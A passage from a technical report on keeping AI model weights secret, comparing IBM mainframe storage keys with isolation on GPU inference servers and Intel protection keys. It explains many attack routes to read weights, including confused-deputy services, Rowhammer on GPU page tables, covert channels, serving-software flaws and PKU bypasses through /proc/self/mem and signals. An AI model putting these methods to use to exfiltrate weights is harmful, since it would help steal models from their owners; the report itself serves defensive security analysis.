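| Unintentionally authorized PC | A routine meant for authorized callers accepts any caller | Restrict the keys from which programs may call it |
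| Untrusted parameters and registers | The routine follows an address in a caller's register under its own key | Use the caller's key |
| Untrusted, indirectly anchored parameters | The routine treats the first parameter list carefully but not the areas that the list points to | Use the caller's key for every one of those areas |
| Control block masquerade | The routine accepts a forged control block from the caller | Find the real block through the system's own records |
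| Buffer overflow | The routine uses a length that is too large for the buffer | Copy the length, then check it |
| Index out of bounds | The routine uses a caller's index that points outside a table | Copy the index, then check it |

The first pattern can result from a single wrong setting. When a programmer registers a PC routine, its AKM value determines which callers may use it. AKM(0) admits only callers with key 0, while AKM(0:15) admits all callers. A routine written for trusted callers probably does not check its input carefully, so the wrong setting lets untrusted callers violate any of its assumptions.

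A masquerade can succeed even when the routine checks storage keys. In another of Schmitz's examples, a service tests whether a control block has key 0 and begins with the right identifying text. The check relies on the fact that only system software can write to memory with key 0. But z/OS saves a suspended program's registers in a control block of its own, the request block, which also has key 0. A caller can load its registers with the identifying text and other chosen values, then pass the address where z/OS saved them, and the forged block will pass both tests.

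Storage keys cannot solve this, because system software did write the data, and the key does not record where the values came from. A service has to start from a pointer it already trusts and follow its own chain of records to the block, while preventing other programs from changing the chain.

Move-with-key instructions deal directly with the two patterns about untrusted parameters. They leave the other four to the programmer's care.

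### Two cases from IBM's files

Woolley and Kasper also describe flaws that IBM's engineers have encountered. In one, a PC routine that any program could call loaded another module and ran it under PSW key 0. Because the module was not reentrant, meaning that several users could not safely run its code at once, z/OS loaded it into memory with key 8. The caller set a timer, interrupted the routine after the load and overwrote the module with its own instructions. The routine then ran those instructions under key 0.

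The fix was to make the module reentrant, so that z/OS would load it into key 0 memory. Whether an outsider could take over the system had depended on reentrancy, a property most programmers would associate with efficiency or reliability. A reviewer who read only the code that copies data would have missed the flaw.

The other case involved reading, which matters more for keeping weights secret. A recovery routine, which runs after an error, displayed data to help programmers find the fault. It ran under a system key and looked for saved registers at the address in register 13. By convention, that register points to a save area, but after an error it could contain any address, so the routine could display protected data stored there.

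IBM's developers changed the routine to write a memory dump instead of displaying the data, unless the failing program's location showed that displaying it was safe. Inference servers also need diagnostics, but a crash handler that can read the weights should be as restricted as possible in what it prints and where it sends the output.

### What the caller's key cannot catch

Copying with the caller's key does not stop a service from returning too much of its own data. Suppose a service has a 200-byte answer in memory with key 0, and the caller asks for 4,000 bytes. The service copies that many to the caller with MOVE WITH DESTINATION KEY. The processor allows the copy because the caller may write to the destination and the service may read the source. The caller receives the answer and the 3,800 bytes stored after it.

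Both key checks are correct, because keys control access to blocks and don't record where an answer ends. The service has to compare the requested length with the length of the answer. An inference program that kept its replies next to the weights could leak weights if it skipped this comparison, whatever storage key the weights had.

Protected data can also leak without being copied. Kasper explains that a comparison instruction leaves behind a condition code, a two-bit result that shows whether one value was equal to, lower than or higher than the other. Suppose a service under key 0 compares a caller's value with data at an address that the caller chose. The caller can interrupt the service with a timer, read the saved condition code in the request block and learn how the protected data compares with its own value. If a service loads protected data into a register, the caller may even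 find the data itself among the saved registers.

In Kasper's example, a comparison reveals that a password's first character is lower than "b", so the password probably begins with "a". A caller who can repeat the comparison with chosen values can find a byte in at most eight tries, because each try can halve the 256 possibilities. A 32-byte encryption key would take at most 256 comparisons, while one terabyte of weights would take up to eight trillion. This attack therefore threatens the key that decrypts the weights much more than the weights in memory.

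The attack depends on interrupting the service at the right moment. Kasper considers a forbidden read by a fully authorized task less likely to be exploitable, because ordinary users cannot interrupt such a task and read its registers. Forbidden writes are almost always dangerous, because the altered data stays in memory, where anyone can use it later.

### Where user keys offer little protection

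Keys 8 to 15 give little protection against a deliberate attack, even if authorized code has no flaws. IBM warns that any program can switch to key 8, so private address spaces have to keep users apart.

Separate address spaces cannot protect common storage, because every address space maps it. Older releases of z/OS allowed programs to create common storage with a user key, and some products used it as a convenient way to share data. Any unauthorized program could then change that data. Ward (2019), in *Vulnerability Patterns on z/OS*, warns that this could lead to the complete compromise of an application, its data and z/OS itself, for example if an authorized program relied on the changed data.

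IBM withdrew support for unrestricted user-key common storage in z/OS 2.4. According to SHARE, an association of IBM mainframe users, programs can no longer obtain ordinary common storage in a user key, change certain common storage to a user key, or create user-key data spaces (separate areas that hold only data) that every program can reach.

IBM made an exception for customers who could not change their old programs. The restricted use common service area (RUCSA) lets administrators choose who may use such storage, and it records each access. It covers only the first of the three removals, and from z/OS 2.4 customers must pay for it. IBM says RUCSA reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and urges customers to stop using this kind of storage.

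A mainframe owner might want several inference programs to share one copy of the weights in common storage, because a second copy would take up another terabyte. The shared copy would need a system key and fetch protection. Ward recommends this arrangement for shared data in general, with a PC or SVC routine that checks what unauthorized callers may see and then reads the data for them. The owner would then depend on that routine to avoid every mistake that could make it a confused deputy.

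### How IBM looks for flaws

IBM has built tools that search for these errors by analyzing program checks, the exceptions that the processor raises when an instruction fails. An authorized service may fail because it used an address supplied by its caller under a system key. The failure is harmless, but the access might have succeeded with a different address.

*Why use zACS?* (Kasper, 2025) describes how the z/OS Authorized Code Scanner calls a service with specially prepared addresses at different places in the parameter list. If an access fails, the scanner compares the failing address with the ones it supplied. A match identifies the parameter the service used as an address. If the service was using a system key instead of the caller's, the scanner reports a potential vulnerability. Once it knows which parameters are addresses, it can supply valid ones and test the next level of data.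 The scanner doesn't need the service's source code or a manual.

The scanner deliberately causes so many failures that customers should never run it on a production system. A companion tool, the z/OS Authorized Code Monitor, can run there because it only examines failures as they happen. It often ignores failures in address spaces where only authorized code can run, to avoid false alarms.

Both tools depend on something failing, so they would probably miss an over-read from one part of a service's memory into another, which normally succeeds and raises no exception. They seem most useful for finding services that use the wrong key on a caller's address, which is the most direct way for a confused deputy to expose weights.

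IBM also takes part in Project Glasswing, a programme with the AI developer Anthropic and other companies to find flaws in important software. IBM (2026) reports that it has been hardening its own products through this work, but lists no results for z/OS.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how many flaws remain, because IBM keeps the details of z/OS integrity problems confidential. Customers with a licensed machine can register for a security portal that lists the fixes they need, with severity scores. IBM (2026) argues that mainframe customers form a small, known group, so it can warn them without also informing attackers, though it grants that open disclosure has advantages too. An outside auditor needs IBM's consent to receive this information from a customer, which would complicate an independent review of a machine that held valuable weights.

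### Everything the owner has to trust

The mainframe's trusted computing base starts with the hardware and firmware. The processor and the I/O channels must compare keys correctly, and the firmware must not interfere with the comparison. If the operating system runs on a hypervisor, the hypervisor must be trusted too, although IBM's later hardware can block it from accessing a guest's memory.

The mainframe must also trust the **kernel** and all other operating system code that runs in supervisor state or under a system key. This code assigns the keys, builds the translation tables and saves the registers of suspended programs. IBM's *Control program and user data accessibility* tells developers to protect authorized code, its work areas and the records of system resources from being overwritten, and to use fetch protection for proprietary information such as passwords. Model weights would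 clearly count as proprietary information, but fetch protection would not hide them from any of this operating system code.

The trusted computing base also includes every authorized program on the machine. Databases, networking software, monitoring tools from other vendors and the customer's own utilities can all get key 0. IBM advises customers to install security fixes even for functions they do not use, because an attacker can call any vulnerable code that is present. Ward, and later Woolley and Kasper, say that one line of code is enough to compromise all security on z/OS.

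The **administrators** belong to the trusted computing base because they choose the authorized programs. SHARE's *The "ABC's" of z/OS Integrity* describes this base as a partnership between IBM and the customer. Ward's list of common weaknesses includes several on the customer's side. Some sites let too many people write to authorized libraries, leave fixes uninstalled, or use authorized programs from a public collection of free mainframe software. Others have an SVC, perhaps added by programmers for convenience, that grants authorization to its caller. Any program that can call it can get key 0 and read the weights.

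## What separates weights from other software on an ordinary inference server?

An ordinary inference server has no storage keys. It uses several layers of software and hardware to separate programs, and the kernel, the hypervisor or the GPU's driver sets the rules for each layer. In a typical setup, an inference program runs in a container inside a virtual machine and keeps its weights in a GPU's memory. Each layer stops some other software from reading those weights, but no layer checks every access.

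### Processes and page tables

A process is a running program together with its memory. Each process has its own page tables, which translate its virtual addresses to physical ones. As on z/OS, a logging tool can't read the inference program's memory because the tool's page tables have no entry for that memory.

The kernel writes the page tables, so kernel code can read any process's memory. On Linux, the administrator account, root, can do the same through debugging interfaces. Depending on the settings, a process can also read the memory of another process running under the same user account.

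If the server maps its weight files into memory, any process with permission to open those files can read the same copy in the page cache. File permissions then control who can read the weights, no matter how well the kernel separates the processes.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes that can access only certain files, network connections and other processes. Operators use containers to package an inference program with the libraries it needs. The container runtime, which is privileged software on the host, configures the kernel to limit what each container can access. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or the runtime can expose them all.

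GPU containers need extra privileged software, such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, to connect them to the host's GPU driver. Researchers found serious flaws in the toolkit in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the cloud security firm Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw that gave a malicious container full control of the host. The flaw arose because a privileged helper program accepted settings from the container's image. On a machine shared by several customers, one customer could have stolen the others' models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

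Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes the 2026 flaw, a time-of-check to time-of-use error like the ones Schmitz warned z/OS programmers about. The flaw could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, and version 1.19.1 fixes it.

In the 2025 case, a privileged program acted on input from an unprivileged one. Authorized z/OS services fail in the same way. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends separating customers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization.

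### Virtual machines

An attacker who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine controls that machine's kernel but not the physical computer. The hypervisor keeps a second set of page tables, which translate the addresses the guest kernel treats as physical into locations in the host's memory. The guest kernel can't change these tables, so it can't reach the host memory used by another customer's virtual machine.

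This doesn't help if the attacker and the inference program are in the same virtual machine, or if the attacker controls the hypervisor. Like ordinary page tables, the hypervisor's tables don't apply to DMA, so device transfers need a separate check.

### The IOMMU and the channel key

The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware between the devices and host memory. It looks up the address of each DMA request in its tables and blocks any request for a page that the tables don't allow. The kernel writes these tables, or the hypervisor does when it gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU. If the IOMMU is switched off, a GPU can access all of host memory.

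The IOMMU does not check a GPU's accesses to its own memory, which holds the weights during inference. It also can't detect harmful data that a device writes to pages it is allowed to use. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues took control of a GPU and used it to attack the host while the IOMMU was on. On the host, the GPU could write only to buffers it shared with NVIDIA's driver. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used lengths and indexes from these buffers without checking them, and they exploited one to become root. They recommend that the driver copy data from the GPU into its own memory and check it before use. IBM gives z/OS programmers almost the same advice about data from callers.

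The IOMMU does a similar job to the key on a mainframe channel program, but it works differently:

| | Mainframe channel key | IOMMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the hardware checks | The channel program's key against the key of each block | Each address against the device's tables |
| What one rule covers | One channel program | Usually one device |
| How finely it divides memory | 16 classes of blocks | Any set of pages |
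| Link to the rule for programs | Programs and channels use the same storage keys | The kernel keeps separate tables for devices |
| What gives full access | Key 0 | Switching it off, or tables that cover all memory |

Suppose a network card is loading weights into a buffer in host memory while handling traffic for an ordinary program. A mainframe could run the first transfer under key 7 and the second under key 8. If a wrong address sent the second transfer into the weights, the key check would stop it. An IOMMU with one set of tables for the whole card would let both transfers reach the weights as long as the buffer stayed in those tables.

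The IOMMU is better than storage keys at confining a device that the owner doesn't trust. It can limit a GPU to a few buffers, whereas a transfer under key 8 can reach every block with key 8. But devices have separate tables from programs, so the kernel can remove a page from a program's tables and mistakenly leave it in a device's. The mainframe rules out this mistake because the same storage key applies to both programs and devices. Neither mechanism protects against the kernel, which can add the weights to any device's tables or start a transfer under key 0.

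### Page tables on the GPU

A GPU has its own page tables. Each process that uses an NVIDIA GPU gets its own GPU address space, and NVIDIA's driver on the host writes the tables that translate its addresses. Another process's GPU code therefore can't normally address the weights. Each table entry also has a read-only bit, which could prevent writes to the weights once the server has loaded them.

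These tables do not restrict the driver. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, added a function to NVIDIA's driver that could copy any part of the GPU's memory to the host. They used it to study how GPU page tables work, but anyone who can install a modified driver could copy weights the same way. An owner who wants to keep weights secret therefore has to trust the host's kernel, even after the weights have moved from host memory to HBM.

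Data can also remain in GPU memory after a program finishes. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered another user's chatbot answers from local memory, the small working memory inside a GPU, because the GPU had not cleared it between programs. Clearing it is the obvious remedy. The attack did not expose a stored copy of the weights.

### Changing GPU memory without permission

Rowhammer is an attack on the memory chips themselves. A program accesses some rows of memory cells so often that electric charge leaks from neighboring rows, flipping bits there. The program can thus change memory it has no permission to write.

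*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs. The flipped bits damaged AI models' weights and reduced the models' accuracy by up to 80 percent. Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach broke secrecy as well as integrity. It flipped bits in the attacker's own GPU page tables, which let the attacker edit the tables and reach all of the GPU's memory. The researchers then copied out a language model's weights. The attack worked because the driver sometimes placed page tables next to users' data, and the researchers suggest keeping the two apart.

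Storage keys would probably have given some protection here. A corrupted page table can point to another program's block, but the block still has its own key, which the mainframe keeps outside ordinary memory. The access would fail unless both programs used the same key or anyone could read the block.

NVIDIA mainly recommends defending against Rowhammer with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On these GPUs, ECC can correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. It takes up about 6 percent of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10 percent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

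*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is not enough to stop bit-flip attacks. Its attack caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on a GPU model where GPUHammer had caused 16. Across four GPU models, it produced 387 groups with two flipped bits and two groups with three, which ECC can't correct. The attack also gained extra privileges on a GPU with ECC switched on.

All of these experiments used workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The *GPUBreach* paper notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM, which data centers use for their largest models. The results show that GPU page tables can fail as a barrier, but not that an attacker can steal a leading model this way today.

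### Dividing one GPU between customers

Small models don't need a whole GPU, so cloud companies sometimes share one between customers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into several instances, each with its own processing units and its own share of the cache and memory. An administrator sets up the instances through the driver. According to NVIDIA, each instance has a separate path through the whole memory system.

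Zhang and colleagues found an exception in the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations that the instances shared. A program in one instance could fill the TLB and slow down a program in another, and the two could use these delays to exchange messages. On a commercial cloud service, this hidden channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8 percent accuracy.

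The attack needs an accomplice program inside the victim's instance that can already read the secret. At that speed, one terabyte of weights would take more than eight years to leak, while a 32-byte encryption key would take about eight milliseconds. Like the condition-code attack on z/OS, the channel mainly threatens the decryption key.

Zhang and colleagues studied the first version of MIG. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a side-channel attack on the GPU's cache, which NVIDIA's MIG does partition between instances. A side channel lets an attacker learn about a program from effects such as timing, without the program's cooperation.

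NVIDIA's other method, vGPU, lets several virtual machines take turns on the processing units while each keeps its own part of the memory. Jin, Guo and Zhang used the TLB to spy across virtual machines sharing a GPU through vGPU. A third option, the Multi-Process Service, runs code from several processes at once. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it for customers who distrust one another, because one process can interfere with the others.

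The owner of a very large model can avoid most of these problems by not sharing GPUs. Such a model fills several GPUs anyway, so the owner gives up little.

### When the serving program gives data away

Isolating programs from each other doesn't protect the weights if the inference program itself sends them to an attacker. In July 2026 CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six vulnerabilities in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. One of them let a remote attacker make a server send out all its weights if the server's operator had not set up API keys, the passwords that client programs use.

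MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication and lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. When CERT/CC published its warning, it had not managed to coordinate a fix with SGLang's maintainers, and no patch existed. It advised operators to keep the service away from untrusted networks and to disable unused functions. Storage keys would not have stopped this attack, because SGLang must be able to read the weights.

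A flaw in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server was closer to the confused deputy problem on the mainframe. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that Triton used a private region of shared memory to pass data between its parts. An error message revealed the region's name, and a public function accepted that name from a remote user without checking who owned the region. An attacker could read and change Triton's private data, and potentially take over the server and steal its models. NVIDIA released a fix in version 25.07 in August 2025.

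A z/OS service can avoid this mistake by copying data under the caller's key. Triton could not have done this even on a mainframe, because its remote users have no PSW key for the processor to check. A server that takes requests over a network has to check each request in its own software.

A third flaw, described in NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), allowed a malicious model published on Hugging Face to run its own code on a vLLM server. This worked only when the operator ran Python in an optimized mode, which skips the kind of check vLLM relied on. vLLM 0.22.0 fixes the flaw.

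In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw of this type in SGLang and ran code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers, according to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The intruder could have watched users' requests, including those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI has since fixed the vulnerability and replaced the affected credentials. An intruder who can run code inside an inference program can generally also read its weights, because the intruder's code shares the program's memory.

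### Why raw memory is easy to interpret

An attacker may also read memory without going through any program on the server, for example by attaching a probe to the hardware. Raw memory has no labels to show which numbers belong to which part of the model, but serving software arranges the weights very regularly, which makes up for the missing labels.

A language model has many layers, each containing several tensors, which are large tables of numbers. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to manage GPU memory, reserves memory in large regions because frequent requests to the GPU driver would slow it down. It usually loads the layers in order, so their addresses increase in regular steps. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) found that 91 percent of the address ranges of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were in contiguous physical memory, as were 96 percent of those of a 14-billion-parameter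 Qwen model.

The weights stay in place while the server runs, so an attacker who obtains only part of the memory can return later for the rest. An attacker with a complete copy can use the weights' regular layout to find where each layer starts and ends.

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can copy a model from the data sent to the GPU. The researchers attached an analyzer to the PCIe bus, which links the processor and the GPU, and recorded the traffic while three small image models ran. Only 1 to 2 percent of the packets were useful, but the researchers rebuilt each model in 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

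The attack requires physical access and an unencrypted bus, and GPUs with confidential computing encrypt bus traffic. A large language model's weights normally cross the bus only when the server loads them, so an attacker would have to record the traffic at that time.

### CloakLM

CloakLM is a defense that scrambles the layout of the weights. It adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM and needs no new hardware. Jain and colleagues designed it against attackers in three positions:

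1. A neighboring customer's virtual machine, or a host that takes no part in serving the model, reaches the GPU's memory over a network or the PCIe bus.
2. A GPU that belongs to someone else reads the weights over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, or a similar network.
3. A person with physical access attaches a probe to the bus or the memory.

The Hermes experiments support the third position well. The evidence for the first is weaker than *CloakLM* suggests. It cites Zhang and colleagues for an attack in which an outside host copies GPU memory at high speed, but their copying tool was a modified driver on the GPU's own host, where *CloakLM* assumes drivers are trustworthy. For the second, *NVBleed* (2025) shows that timing differences on NVLink can leak information, but this gives an attacker much less than reading another GPU's memory would.

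CloakLM's defense has three tiers. Tier 0 fills unused capacity on the PCIe bus with harmless transfers, which slows down anyone copying data over it. Tier 1 loads the layers in random order, so their virtual addresses no longer show the structure of the model. Tier 2 spreads the weights over random physical pages and can move them again while the server runs. The inference program keeps using the same virtual addresses, so it doesn't have to track the moves.

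Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs:

| Test | Ordinary server | With CloakLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address ranges in contiguous physical memory, Llama 8B | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Address ranges in contiguous physical memory, Qwen 14B | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Rebuilding a model from a memory copy in about 8 hours | Worked up to 11 GB | Impractical even at 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB over the PCIe bus | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
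| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from bus traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5, no better than guessing |

For the last test, the researchers simulated the bus traffic in software because a real attack would have needed special hardware.

Infrequent scrambling had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. Each shuffle of the physical pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds. The extra bus traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model. If that trend continued, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 20 minutes longer to load.

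The result for rebuilt models depends heavily on the simulated attacker's method, which was to try different orders of the memory segments until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages of 2 megabytes each, which can be in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many to try. A better attacker might look for numerical patterns that continue from one page to the next, or compare the pages with a similar public model.

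Jain and colleagues say CloakLM is meant to make theft harder, not impossible. They say it can't withstand a compromised operating system, hypervisor or firmware on the serving host. Its protection therefore depends on a trustworthy operating system, as the mainframe's does.

They also exclude attackers who can read the mapping from virtual to physical pages. This exclusion covers more attackers than it seems to, because NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory. Zhang and colleagues extracted all of the page tables from their memory copies. An attacker with a full copy of the GPU's memory could probably use the tables to put the scrambled pages back in order, and would then only need to work out the order of the layers.

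## Could the protection keys in today's processors guard weights?

Processes, containers and virtual machines do not protect the weights from an attacker's code running inside the inference program. Many current processors can divide memory within a single program, with a mechanism like the mainframe's storage keys. Intel's version, protection keys for user pages (PKU), can hide weights in host memory from most of the inference program's code with little overhead. But the program can change its own permissions, and the keys do not protect weights in an accelerator's memory.

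### How PKU works

Intel has included PKU in its server processors since the Skylake generation, and AMD since Zen 3, according to *Unlimited Lives* (2022). It works like this:

1. The kernel gives each page of a program's memory a key from 0 to 15. It writes the key into four bits of the page's entry in the page tables.
2. Each processor core has a 32-bit register called PKRU, with two permission bits for each key. For key *i*, bit 2*i* turns off all access, and bit 2*i*+1 turns off writing.
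3. When the program reads or writes a page, the processor first applies the ordinary page permissions, then the two PKRU bits for the page's key.
4. To change its permissions, the program loads a new value into PKRU with an instruction called WRPKRU, which needs no privilege.

The whole check is short:

```
check(access, page, pkru):
    if the page tables forbid the access:
        raise a page fault
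    if access == INSTRUCTION_FETCH:
        allow
    if pkru[2 * page.key] == 1:
        raise a page fault
    if access == WRITE and pkru[2 * page.key + 1] == 1:
        raise a page fault
    otherwise:
        allow
```

PKU can remove permissions that the page tables grant, but it can't add any. It also ignores instruction fetches, as *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) notes, so a program can run code on a page that it can't read. The kernel saves and restores PKRU when it switches between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), so each thread has its own permissions.

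PKU is attractive because it is fast. *libmpk* (2018) measured about 20 processor cycles for a change to PKRU. In the older method, the kernel changes the page permissions, which takes longer the more pages there are. A single WRPKRU instruction can open or close a terabyte of weights for one thread.

### PKU and storage keys compared

| | PKU | Mainframe storage keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the key is attached to | A page-table entry, so to one program's view of the memory | The real 4-kilobyte block |
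| What the processor compares it with | A register with permissions for all 16 keys | The single PSW key |
| Who can change the active permissions | Any code in the program | System software; ordinary programs only within their PSW key mask |
| Reads and writes | Separate bits for each key | A matching key allows both; other keys can read if the block has no fetch protection |
| Instruction fetches | Not checked | Checked like reads |
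| Number of keys | 16 in each process | 16 for the whole machine |
| Device transfers (DMA) | Not checked | Checked against the channel program's key |

PKU controls read and write access more precisely than mainframe storage keys do. An inference thread can have read-only access to the weights and full access to everything else, whereas a mainframe program whose key matches a block can always write to it.

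Mainframe storage keys are better than PKU at covering every route to the same memory. Under PKU, if an inference program maps its weight file and gives the mapping a key, another program can map the same file without that key. Devices also bypass PKU, because its keys are in the page tables.

But the biggest difference is that PKU lets any code in the program change the active permissions. All sixteen keys are therefore as weak against a deliberate attack as key 8 on z/OS.

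### Opening the weights only to compute

Suppose an inference program runs on the main processor and keeps its weights in host memory. It gives the weights key 1 and leaves everything else under key 0. Three values of PKRU are enough:

| PKRU value | Access to the weights | When the program uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Read and write | While loading the weights |
| 4 | None | While handling the network, requests and logs |
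| 8 | Read only | Inside the compute routine |

When a request arrives, the thread that parses it runs with PKRU set to 4. The thread then enters the compute routine, which sets PKRU to 8, multiplies the input by the weights, writes the result to ordinary memory and sets PKRU back to 4. Meanwhile, other threads can parse other requests without getting access to the weights.

If a bug makes the parser read from an address among the weights, the page tables allow the read because the page belongs to the same process. But the access-disable bit for key 1 is set, so the processor raises a fault, and Linux normally ends the program. On an ordinary server the read would succeed, and the parser might send part of the weights to a user.

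The compute routine must clear secrets from registers and the stack before it returns. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018) give this warning about trusted code in *ERIM*, which uses the same pattern to protect a secret number. In a program with several threads, the routine also needs private stacks. Otherwise a compromised thread could alter the return address of a thread that currently has access to the weights.

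PKU does not stop three other kinds of reader:

- The kernel writes the page tables, so it can change the keys or map the weights somewhere else.
- A debugger with permission to inspect the process can read the weights through the kernel, which does not apply the process's keys to such requests.
- Malicious code inside the process can run WRPKRU itself and open the weights.

A bug in the compute routine is also beyond PKU's reach, because the routine has the weights open while it runs.

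### Guarding the instruction that opens the key

ERIM was one of the first systems to address malicious code. It divides a program into a trusted part, which may open the protected memory, and an untrusted part, which may contain any code. The untrusted part can enter the trusted part only through a call gate, a short sequence of instructions that uses WRPKRU twice.

One WRPKRU instruction opens the memory, and the processor then goes immediately to a fixed entry point in the trusted code. A second WRPKRU closes the memory, and the instructions after it check that the memory is closed. If an attacker jumps to the second WRPKRU with a value that would open the memory, the check ends the program.

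ERIM must also make sure no other usable WRPKRU exists. This is difficult on Intel processors because instructions vary in length and a program can jump to any byte. WRPKRU consists of the bytes 0F 01 EF, so an attacker can use those three bytes even if they are part of a longer instruction or a constant. XRSTOR, an instruction that restores saved registers, can change PKRU too. ERIM scans code before the program may run it. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 program files from five Linux distributions, found 1,213 occurrences of the two instructions, and designed rules for rewriting unsafe sequences into harmless ones.

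*Hodor* (Hedayati, Gravani and colleagues, 2019) puts sensitive data inside protected libraries and uses the processor's hardware breakpoints to watch each stray WRPKRU instruction. Intel processors have only four such breakpoints, but of about 108,000 program files in the Fedora distribution, only two contained five or more strays.

Both systems trust the kernel and assume that the trusted part of the program has no exploitable bugs. The second assumption is reasonable for a small encryption library, but it would be harder to defend for a compute routine that includes a large, frequently updated AI framework.

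### Attacks that go through the kernel

In *PKU Pitfalls* (2020), Connor, McDaniel and colleagues bypassed the protection of both ERIM and Hodor by using the kernel as a confused deputy. Linux generally treats a process as one unit of trust, so many of its services do not check whether a request came from the trusted or the untrusted part of the process.

The simplest attack uses /proc/self/mem, a file through which a process can read its own memory. Reads through this file ignore page permissions and protection keys, so a compromised parser could open it and copy out the weights without changing PKRU. An attacker could also exploit signals, which Linux uses to interrupt a program. After a signal, the kernel restores the program's saved registers, including PKRU, and the attacker can give the kernel a forged copy that allows access under every key.

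Voulimeneas, Vinck and colleagues (2022) reported more flaws in *You Shall Not (by)Pass! Practical, Secure, and Fast PKU-based Sandboxing*. They found that Hodor did not monitor XRSTOR and updated its breakpoints only for the current thread, which left other threads free to run a stray WRPKRU. When the researchers tried ERIM on a newer version of Linux, it could not remove all the unsafe instructions from standard libraries. ERIM then blocked the affected pages, and even trivial programs stopped early.

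In *Jenny*, Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues (2022) examined the Linux system calls and found several that ignore PKU. One of them, madvise, can erase protected pages, so an attacker who can't read the weights could still destroy the copy in memory. Core dumps, the files in which Linux may save a program's memory after a crash, are worse for secrecy. The attacker crashes the program, waits for it to restart and reads the previously protected memory from the file. An inference server that uses PKU should disable core dumps, or at least exclude the weights from them.

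### What the repairs cost

The obvious fix is to inspect system calls from the untrusted part and refuse dangerous ones. Schrammel and colleagues report that an early attempt by Connor and colleagues, which used Linux's debugging interface, cut the throughput of the NGINX web server by 60 percent. Newer fixes are much faster.

Voulimeneas and colleagues built Cerberus, which combines a small kernel patch with a separate monitoring process. It stopped every attack they tested except the forged signal data. Jenny checks system calls inside the program itself, with help from a small kernel module, and also handles signals safely. *The Endokernel* (2021) describes a related system that removes WRPKRU from untrusted code and controls the remaining uses through nested call gates.

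| System | What it isolated | Cost | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERIM | Encryption keys in NGINX | At most 4.8% of throughput | Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues |
| ERIM | A JavaScript runtime from a database library | 4.3% on average | Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues |
| Hodor | An in-memory database with very small transactions | 9.85% | Hedayati and colleagues |
| Hodor | The same database with larger transactions | 1.5% | Hedayati and colleagues |
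| ERIM with Cerberus | Encryption keys in three server programs | 0.47% on average | Voulimeneas and colleagues |
| Jenny | Two NGINX modules | 0 to 5% | Schrammel and colleagues |

The slowdown depends mostly on how often the program opens and closes the protected memory. Hodor's database completed more than two million very small transactions per second on each core, and each one involved a switch. Inference would need far fewer switches. A program running a 100-layer model at 100 tokens (pieces of text) per second would open the weights 10,000 times per second, even if it opened them separately for every layer. The slowest switches in the ERIM experiments averaged 260 cycles. If opening and closing each took that long, switching would use about 0.2 percent of a 2.6-gigahertz core's time.

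The obstacle is keeping the list of dangerous system calls complete as Linux changes, not speed. Schrammel and colleagues based their analysis on the documentation for Linux 5.4. They recommend allowing only the system calls a program needs, because a new system call might open another way around PKU. An inference program also needs the GPU driver's interfaces, so somebody would have to examine those too.

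### Keys that a program can't freely change

Like PKU, Arm's Permission Overlay Extension (POE) lets a program change its own permissions, and Linux supports both through the same interface. Arm's older memory domains required the kernel to make each change, which was safer but slower. IBM's Power processors, a separate line from its mainframes, have 32 keys and a mask that limits which permissions a program can change, much like the PSW key mask.

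*Efficient Sealable Protection Keys for RISC-V* (2020) proposes SealPK, a hardware fix that supports 1,024 keys. A developer can restrict the permission-changing instruction to a fixed range of code, so an attacker could not use a copy of it found elsewhere in the program.

Arm has announced POE2, a successor to POE that would suit an owner of weights better. Sartakov (2026) explains in *Complets* that POE2 takes permissions from tables that the operating system controls. Permission depends on the key of the page that contains the running code, the key of the memory being accessed, the type of access, and a number that represents the thread's current state. The kernel could therefore let only code on the compute routine's pages read the weights. Malicious code elsewhere in the process could not grant itself the same right.

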